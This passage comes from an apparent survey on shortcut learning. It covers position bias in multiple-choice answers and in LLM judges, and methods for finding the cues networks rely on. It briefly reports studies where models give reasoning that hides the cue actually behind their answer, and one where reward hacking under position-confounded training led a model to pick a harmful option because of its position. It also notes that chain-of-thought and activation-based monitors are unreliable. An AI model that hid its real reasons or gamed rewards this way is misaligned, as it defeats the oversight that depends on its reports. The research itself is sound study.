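| Full training set | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

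A smaller training set can't explain the drop, because BERT scored 85.1 overall when trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. When Ko and colleagues kept the first-sentence questions but shuffled the sentences in each passage, BERT's score rose from 37.5 to 81.9. XLNet, which represents the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, scored 45.3 when trained on the unshuffled passages, only slightly better than BERT.

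The correction adds a fixed bonus for position during training. If p_i is the probability the network gives to word i, training uses

softmax(log p_i + g·b_i),

where b_i is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the others, and softmax turns the results back into probabilities. Since the bonus already points to the first sentence, the network gains little by learning to do so itself, and has to learn which words answer the question. The researchers remove the bonus after training.

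The score depended heavily on the size of g. With g fixed at 1, the bonus multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only 2.7, and the score rose to just 42.2. When the network set g for each example, g averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700, and the score rose to the 81.6 shown in the table. This version worked less well on a collection of news articles, where it raised the score from 28.0 to 44.5, compared with 69.9 for a model trained on the full collection.

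This experiment is a limited guide to current language models. Ko and colleagues created the extreme skew on purpose, and current models write their answers instead of selecting them from a passage. The researchers expected models that write answers to be less affected, but did not test this.

### A preference for the letter or for the place

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested the effect of answer position in multiple-choice questions. They moved the right answers in MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, so that every one had the same letter, and left the questions and options otherwise unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of three of the 20 models they studied.

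| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B (instruction-tuned) | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With all the right answers at A, Llama-30B overtakes GPT-3.5-turbo, which was 14 points ahead in the original order.

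Option A is also the first option, so these figures don't show whether the model prefers the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by changing the labels. In one version, they shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear in any position (B, D, A, C, for example). In another, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option, so that only a preference for position could remain.

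The measure of bias was the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across questions grouped by the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters, although removing them also changes how the model has to answer, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate their effect. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, so the position of the options also mattered in those models.

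Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, did not consistently prefer the same option letters, so the fact that some letters are more often correct in the training data is at best a partial explanation for the bias. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order did not reduce the bias, and asking it to reason step by step reduced it only slightly.

To correct for a model's bias toward certain answer letters, Zheng and colleagues assume that a letter's probability is proportional to that bias multiplied by the probability the model would give the accompanying option without it. They estimate the bias by rotating the options in about 5% of the questions, then divide the letter probabilities for the remaining questions by that estimate.

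### Where option order still matters

The effect of answer order has almost disappeared on questions that strong models can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared original and shuffled options on 633 logical reasoning questions from practice tests for the American law school entrance exam. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 97.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 99.1% to 98.9%. No model changed between right and wrong on more than five questions. These models date from 2025, and their accuracy near 99% leaves few questions on which a preference for a letter could decide the answer.

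*Perception or Prejudice* (2026) measured how unevenly 27 models that take both pictures and text spread their choices over the answer letters. The unevenness was 0.7 for GPT-5.5, 10.2 for the older GPT-4o-mini and 19.5 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, the worst model. Zheng and colleagues avoided this kind of measure because it also depends on how evenly the right answers are spread over the letters. That matters little when comparing models on the same questions, and the gap between the best and worst models is large.

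Order has a much larger effect on small models tuned to pick one option from a list, such as the right tool for a request. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five such models, and shuffling the options changed between 31.4% and 54.9% of their answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. All five gave the same answer when given the same request twice, so random variation can't explain the changes.

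Language models are more sensitive to the order of options when the list is longer. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that order reduced accuracy only slightly with four options, but many models got sharply worse with as few as ten. A model with 27 billion parameters lost only about 3 fewer points of accuracy than one with 2.2 billion. Part of the reason is that models become less certain as the list grows. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Gemma 4 12B gave its top option a probability below 0.9 on 7% of questions with two options and 29% of questions with 20. Uncertainty isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B was uncertain about as often as Gemma, but shuffling the options changed more of its answers.

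Small effects can also add up when a model makes many choices in a row, as it does when navigating a website. If reordering the options would change one choice in 20, and the choices are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten choices would change.

### Examples whose answer is always "A"

A model can also pick up a positional cue from its prompt, without further training. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the answer was always "(A)", then a new question to reason through step by step. The models wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" and didn't mention the pattern, as Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the answer depended on the content of the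 options.

A year later, Chua and colleagues tried the same pattern on a version of GPT-3.5 and dropped it from their tests because it barely affected the model's answers.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar pattern on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical questions and three solved examples whose answer was always B. When the right answer was not B, the models picked B only 1 to 2% of the time, and their accuracy did not fall. They followed an explicit wrong hint in 74 to 85% of cases, so they were not simply ignoring the prompt. But three examples make a short pattern, and the models could already answer 86 to 92% of these questions.

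Difficulty seems to matter here as well. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention the cues that sway them more often than older models do. But Duzan and Stickland (2026) reported in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that positional patterns in the examples still changed 10 to 34% of answers to very hard questions, and that most models' written reasoning seldom mentioned these patterns.

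### Models that judge two answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two answers to the same question is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often judges gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped, and found that most judges at the time favoured the first answer. The version of GPT-3.5 that Chua and colleagues tested changed its verdict in 51% of pairs.

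Chua and colleagues tried to train such inconsistencies away by teaching the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. This worked for several other cues, but it lowered the rate of inconsistency when answers were swapped only to 49%. They point out that the method needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and two answers must always be listed in some order.

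The usual measure of order effects today is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which swapping the answers changes which one wins. Some of these flips can be noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical comparisons with the judges' randomness setting at zero, and one judge's verdicts still changed about 2.9% of the time. Swapping the answers in that test did not change which model won overall, but the two models differed clearly in quality, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

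*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives flip rates for 16 judges on two sets of comparisons, MT-Bench and the harder JudgeBench.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 16 judges | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had flip rates on JudgeBench that were 0.58 times those on MT-Bench. So the strongest judges are steadier, at least on these sets, and harder comparisons don't always make order matter more. Small models can be far less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs, and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

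Reasoning before the verdict also helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that model judges were more consistent with their reasoning mode on than off, including when the order of the answers was swapped.

Language models used as judges no longer generally favour the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at comparisons of text summaries in which the judge's verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such comparisons. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, and favoured the second position in 68 and the first in 38. A correction that assumes a preference for the first answer would therefore make Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts worse.

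*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with a set of reference answers. The judges' first verdicts matched the reference in 60 to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't flip the verdict, but in only 47 to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance. A linear probe on a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict could partly predict which pairs would flip, which might reduce the number of pairs that need to be judged twice.

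### A judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, picks the first answer in about 60% of pairs when judging. If systems X and Y produce equally good answers and X's answer always comes first, such a judge will pick X about 60% of the time, and X will look like the better system.

Showing the judge every pair in both orders removes its bias toward the first answer from the score, because each system comes first equally often. If system X wins 60% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 40% of those in which it comes second, its average is (60 + 40)/2 = 50%.

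The judge itself still responds to order, because swapping the answers changes its verdict for some pairs. The 60% figure doesn't determine how many. The table shows three invented judges, each given 100 pairs in both orders.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X both times | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| Y both times | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| First place both times | 20 | 36 | 30 |
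| Second place both times | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Share of verdicts for the first place | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| X's average score | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Judges 1 and 2 have the same average bias, but Judge 2 flips more than twice as often. Judge 3 flips the most, even though it has no average bias. Any judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time can have a flip rate anywhere between 20% and 100%.

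The order of the options in scoring instructions can change how a language model judges answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order for several judge models. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average bias, but its top-ranked answer still changed in 21 to 38% of cases.

If swapping the order of two answers flips the verdict, each answer wins once, so averaging produces a tie. This is fair to both systems but doesn't show which answer is better. Averaging therefore works well for comparing two systems over many pairs, but less well for judging a particular pair.

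### When verdicts become rewards

Training often needs verdicts on particular pairs. In reinforcement learning, developers can have a judge compare a model's answers and use the verdicts as the reward. If the judge from the example saw each pair in only one order, two equally good answers would win 60% and 40% of the time just because of their positions. This adds noise to the reward when the order is random, but if some kinds of answer come first more often, training will favour them because of their position. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) raises the same concern about judges that compare images.

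The simplest precaution is to judge each pair of answers in both orders, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) does. To reduce the number of comparisons, its method can compare each answer in a group with one randomly chosen member instead of with every other answer. Counting both orders, eight answers then take 14 comparisons instead of 56.

Other remedies change the judge. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty when the judge's verdicts in the two orders don't mirror each other. *J1* (2025) trains judges on both orders and rewards consistent verdicts. It also tries judges that score each answer alone, which removes the order but sometimes produces ties.

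Correcting only the average position bias isn't enough. The judge in *Writing-Zero* at first favoured the second answer. Further training brought the average share of verdicts for the first answer close to 50%, but the share continued to vary from one batch of training data to the next until the researchers added a weighting to steady it.

In all these cases, the model in training can't directly exploit the judge's preference because it doesn't choose where its answer appears, but a model that answers multiple-choice questions does choose a position. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on mathematics questions in a way that rewarded option A. Several of them then chose A more often than control models did on MMLU questions, which were not used in training. In a crossed test with a single prompt, moving a harmful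 option into or out of position A changed the rate at which one of these models chose it by about 84 percentage points, while the control models' rates hardly changed. The option's wording stayed the same, so the model must have been responding to its position, though one prompt can't show how common this behavior is.

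## Ways to test which cues a network uses

Researchers could run a crossed test on option A because they already suspected that position mattered. Other methods depend less on suspecting a particular cue in advance, but most of them reveal less about which cues the network uses.

Testers can measure held-out accuracy without suspecting any particular cue, but it can't separate cues that predict the same labels, and the worse network can even score higher. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. They compared this classifier with a version trained after people had removed many words that were unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

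| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on a separate religion collection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by held-out accuracy would choose the first classifier, which is almost 12 points worse on the separate collection.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap marks the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. The simplest kind sets each pixel's brightness by the gradient, which is how fast the network's output changes as that pixel changes.

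The gradient can miss the cue behind a confident decision. If a network converts a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the slope of this curve is 0.25 when s is 0 but less than 0.007 when s is 5. Once a cue has made the network very confident, small changes to any pixel, including those that show the cue, barely affect the probability. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the horse tag, instead divides the output f(x) among the pixels, so that their shares R_p add up to f(x).

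Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, doesn't need access to the network's internal values. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them, and records the network's output for each altered picture. It then fits a weighted sum, g(z) = w·z, to these outputs, where z_i is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. Altered pictures closer to the original count more in the fit. If greying out the snow typically lowers the probability of "wolf" by 0.4 and greying out the animal's face lowers it by 0.05, the snow gets a weight of 0.4 and the face 0.05. The heatmap shows the patches with the largest weights.

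LIME can explain an image's label only by the presence or absence of particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME can't explain because the label depends on the colour of the whole picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to find out whether such explanations help people. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

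"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered again after seeing the same pictures marked to show which regions had influenced each prediction.

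| Answer | Before the heatmaps | After the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The heatmaps probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. All the students had taken a course in machine learning, both errors suggested that snow was the cue, and almost half the students had thought of snow without a heatmap. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without heatmaps, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

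### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, groups heatmaps by similarity so that a person does not have to examine thousands of them. It links the heatmaps for one class, with stronger links between more similar ones, and calculates a set of numbers (eigenvalues) that describe how they are connected. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the heatmaps fall into distinct groups. A person then examines examples from each group.

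For the older classifier that used the horse tag, the analysis produced four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. For the deep network, large gaps for the class "aeroplane" led the researchers to find that the network used the artificial margins.

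The method can only group what the heatmaps show, and a person still has to work out what each group has in common. The heatmaps suggested which cues to test, but the evidence that the classifiers used those cues came from editing the tag and the margins.

### Shortcuts the user doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations are as good at exposing shortcuts as the husky study and the horse tag suggest. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as using the shortcut if making the same change to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In comparison models without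 the shortcut, this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers scored how closely heatmaps from four methods matched an ideal map that marked only the tag on hand X-rays. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and above 0.75 are high. The heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when a model used the tag, but they still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models shown the same tagged images. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it.

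Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the heatmaps of models with and without the shortcut had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The low scores mean that the shortcut changed the heatmaps, but a developer usually has no model without the shortcut for comparison and would not know they had changed. For the blurred background, all four methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

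Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, scores how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

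| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the model. The husky experiment had a different result, perhaps because its students knew about spurious correlations and had seen two errors that suggested the model relied on snow.

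*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is, and argues that some may be effective at detecting it. But even if explanations from sound and unsound models differ measurably, a person who sees only one model's explanations may not notice anything wrong.

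### Changing the input

Changing one cue in a photograph while keeping everything else the same is hard. Covering the snow behind a wolf with a grey rectangle removes the snow but also adds a shape that the network may never have seen in training. If the network then makes a mistake, the cause could be the missing snow or the unfamiliar rectangle. LIME has the same problem, because it bases its explanation on pictures with grey patches.

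One solution is to compare the edit with an equally unnatural one that leaves the cue in place. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto both matching and mismatched backgrounds, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the original pictures, 60% when the background is covered, and 75% when equally large areas elsewhere are covered. Then only 15 of the 30 points lost can be attributed to the background itself, assuming both edits are equally disruptive in other ways.

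A crossed test is less vulnerable to this problem because a network that relies on the cue should give a particular wrong answer. An unfamiliar edit may make a network less accurate, but there is usually no reason for it to favour one class. The strangeness of the edited picture is therefore a poor explanation for why the network classified a car as a "horse" when the horse tag was added.

Researchers can change simulated environments more cleanly than photographs, but the changes can also create situations unfamiliar to the network. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran through the permeable wall had never encountered such a wall in training.

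Researchers can also remove an entire input channel, such as a robot's speed reading. They can set the channel to zero in a trained network, but this may produce inputs unlike any in the training data. Training a new network without the channel avoids that problem, but the new network may learn a different rule from the original. For example, if speed and the camera image both indicate when to brake, a new network without the speed reading might brake just as well by using the image, even if the original network relied entirely on speed.

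Removing one cue at a time can also miss cues when any one of them is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a network answers "cow" if it detects either grass or horns. If a picture shows a horned cow on grass, removing just the grass or just the horns doesn't change the answer. Removing the grass from a picture of a hornless cow would change it, which would show that the network uses grass.

### Removing information inside the network

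Researchers can also look for a cue in a network's internal activity, usually by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from that activity. A probe can be accurate because it has learned patterns of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a check for this, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probes get 90% right for the real cue and 85% for the random labels, most of the accuracy on the real cue may come from the probe's flexibility. But passing this check doesn't show that the network uses the information.

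Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information a probe had found. A network's activity at one layer is a list of numbers h, which can be pictured as a point in space. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property finds a direction w that separates the two answers. The researchers remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

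If a network's representation h is (3, 4) and a linear probe's direction w is (1, 0), removing that direction from h leaves (0, 4), and the probe can no longer use the first number. Researchers then train another probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Its accuracy was about 94% before they removed anything, because in this test the input included the word BERT had to predict. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

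| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity, such as a person | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
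| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell fairly well whether a word started a phrase, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

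The phrase result also depends on the task. Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT with the word hidden, as it is in most of BERT's training. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use this information slightly when it has to work out a missing word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a network may have used information even if removing it leaves performance unchanged, because another part may hold a copy or reach the same answer by a different route. Removal can also take out more than the target information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct property back as an extra input and retraining its final step. Word accuracy recovered to more than 92% for both versions of part of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

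### Moving the cheese inside a network

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. If the output changes to match the other input, the replaced part carried information that the network uses. Huang and Chang used this method on their counting network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied it to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top right corner.

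Researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether it would do so 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for route length. It therefore responded to both the cheese and the corner, depending on the maze.

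About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. This showed only that a person could read the cheese's position from those channels.

To test whether the network used these 11 channels, researchers replaced their values with values from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed the move in 11%. The difference is good evidence that the network uses the channels to locate the cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information, although mixing activity from two mazes could itself disrupt the network.

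Mini and colleagues also changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at this layer, setting it to 5.5 in a single channel, and the agent often headed for the matching place in the maze. They averaged the probability of each move along the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that they had not found.

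They also tried changing the whole layer. They recorded how its activity differed with and without cheese, and subtracted that difference while the agent was in a maze. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. When they did the same for the corner, adding the difference drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. A researcher who had tried only subtraction might have concluded that the corner didn't matter, although the agent went there in many mazes.

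### Searching for shortcuts in text

The tests so far need someone to name a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present a method that proposes cues for text classifiers and then tests them. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false.
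2. The method runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It looks at examples where a pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does without the pattern.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while keeping their meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls by enough, the method counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

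Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, including the well-known links between shared words and "follows" and between negation and "contradicts". In the final test, BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same results in all three training runs of each model. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high for sentence pairs with this pattern, but neither model measurably relied on it.

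In film reviews, the method found patterns strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but none of the 13 it could test changed the classifier's decisions. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, because a sentiment classifier should use words of praise. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so they presumably replaced one word of praise with another. The result therefore probably shows that the classifier didn't depend on particular words, though it may still have relied on praise in general.

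The edits don't always preserve the correct label, which stayed the same in 94 of 100 accepted edits that were checked. The method often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each may include the effects of the others. It also misses any shortcut that can't be written as a simple rule, such as a general style of writing. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the method found terms for six of eight identity groups that people had previously annotated, but missed "male" and "female".

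### Searching for shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, explain individual decisions by silencing short pieces of a recording to find which ones matter to the classifier. They keep roughly the most important tenth, and six audio-language models describe what remains. For each class, another language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings and are specific to that class. The method reports a description if at least three of the six audio models support it.

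To test which cues a network uses, Bolaños and colleagues trained five classifiers on recordings in which one kind of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They then compared each classifier's performance on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The table gives the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all other sounds.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with accompanying sound | Recall without it | Relevant description found |
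|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The classifiers had learned a shortcut in the first four cases but not in the fifth. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. "Continuous Sound" would at least have given someone a reason to listen to the bird recordings. The method did not report a clock for the dog classifier, or any of the planted sounds for five classifiers trained without them.

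There were no false alarms by this count, but it covers only the planted sounds. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method also reported "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". Many of the applause recordings did contain crowds, so "Crowd Noise" may be a real cue. The "explosion" was a mislabeled burst of applause. The "beep" was probably music that the method had cut off abruptly, which would be another case of an unnatural edit producing misleading evidence.

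One of the six audio models did identify the wind by itself, but a developer who didn't know about the shortcut would have had no way to tell that this was the model to trust.

### Turning internal activity into words

Newer tools translate a language model's internal activity into text, which could reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test. But these tools can also take shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that a tool may reconstruct the original input from the activity and generate a plausible explanation from that input alone. Recent studies found this problem to be severe and common, so a convincing description is not enough to show which cues a model used.

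In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) gives several reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update*, including the concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The company already uses monitors based on tools that translate network activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

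### What a negative result shows

If changing a cue never changes a network's decision, the network doesn't depend on that cue for the changes and inputs tested. Testing more cases can rule out rarer effects. If the decision stays the same in 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that the change would affect fewer than 1% of similar cases. If it affected 1% of them, all 300 decisions would stay the same only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

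This calculation doesn't cover other kinds of input. Someone who tested the maze agent only with distant cheese might have concluded that it ignored cheese altogether. The calculation also doesn't cover other changes to the same cue. A network might ignore a small hospital tag in the left corner of an X-ray but respond to a larger one on the right.

A search that finds no unknown cues is harder to interpret, because the method may have been unable to find the cues that exist. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first part of their search on several sets of answers that people had compared for quality. In one set, which tested how precisely answers followed instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns was significantly associated with people's choices. They could not tell whether the set had no such patterns or only patterns that their programs couldn't express.

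## Whether a designer's list of observations can be trusted

Searching a trained network for unknown cues takes a lot of work and can miss them, so it would help to know in advance which variables its decisions can depend on. The designer's list of what the network observes seems to provide this information. Designers can reason from such a list by drawing causal influence diagrams before training.

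### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for the decision, the utility (the score or reward to be maximised) and other variables. Arrows represent causal influence. An arrow from a variable into the decision is called an information link, and it means that the agent observes that variable when it decides. The observation set contains all the variables with such an arrow.

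In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He knows the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived, so both have information links to his decision. The utility is how green the grass is, which depends on the weather and on whether he waters it. Because the weather also affects the forecast, the forecast helps him decide, but the newspaper's arrival does not.

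Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. An observation X is material if deleting its information link to the decision D lowers the best expected utility V* that any policy can achieve:

V*(without X → D) < V*(with X → D).

Whether an observation is material depends on the probabilities involved, which designers often don't know. Another test needs only the graph's arrows. An observation X is nonrequisite if an agent that already knows its decision D and its other observations can't learn anything more about the utility U from X. In symbols, X ⟂ U | (Pa ∪ {D}) \ {X}, where Pa is the set of observations and ⟂ means that no path in the graph carries information between X and U. Information passes along A → B → C or A ← B → C unless the agent knows B. It passes along A → B ← C only if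 the agent knows B or something that B causes.

An earlier paper, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues' *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), gives an example of a nonrequisite observation that is correlated with the answer. An app recommends how many calories someone should eat, based on their step count and an estimate of how far they walked. The estimate is related to how active the person is, but the app calculated it from the step count, so it adds no information.

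A designer can't cross out a variable just because it is unrelated to the answer by itself, since it may be needed to interpret another variable. For example, the lighting in a shop is unrelated to whether a fruit is ripe, but anyone judging ripeness by colour needs to know if the light is red.

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The agent need not observe the variable directly. Mr Jones's decision responds to the weather through the forecast, much as Hans responded to the card through the questioner's posture. To find the possible response incentives, one first deletes the information links from all nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram then permits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains. "Permits" means that some choice of probabilities for the diagram would produce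 one.

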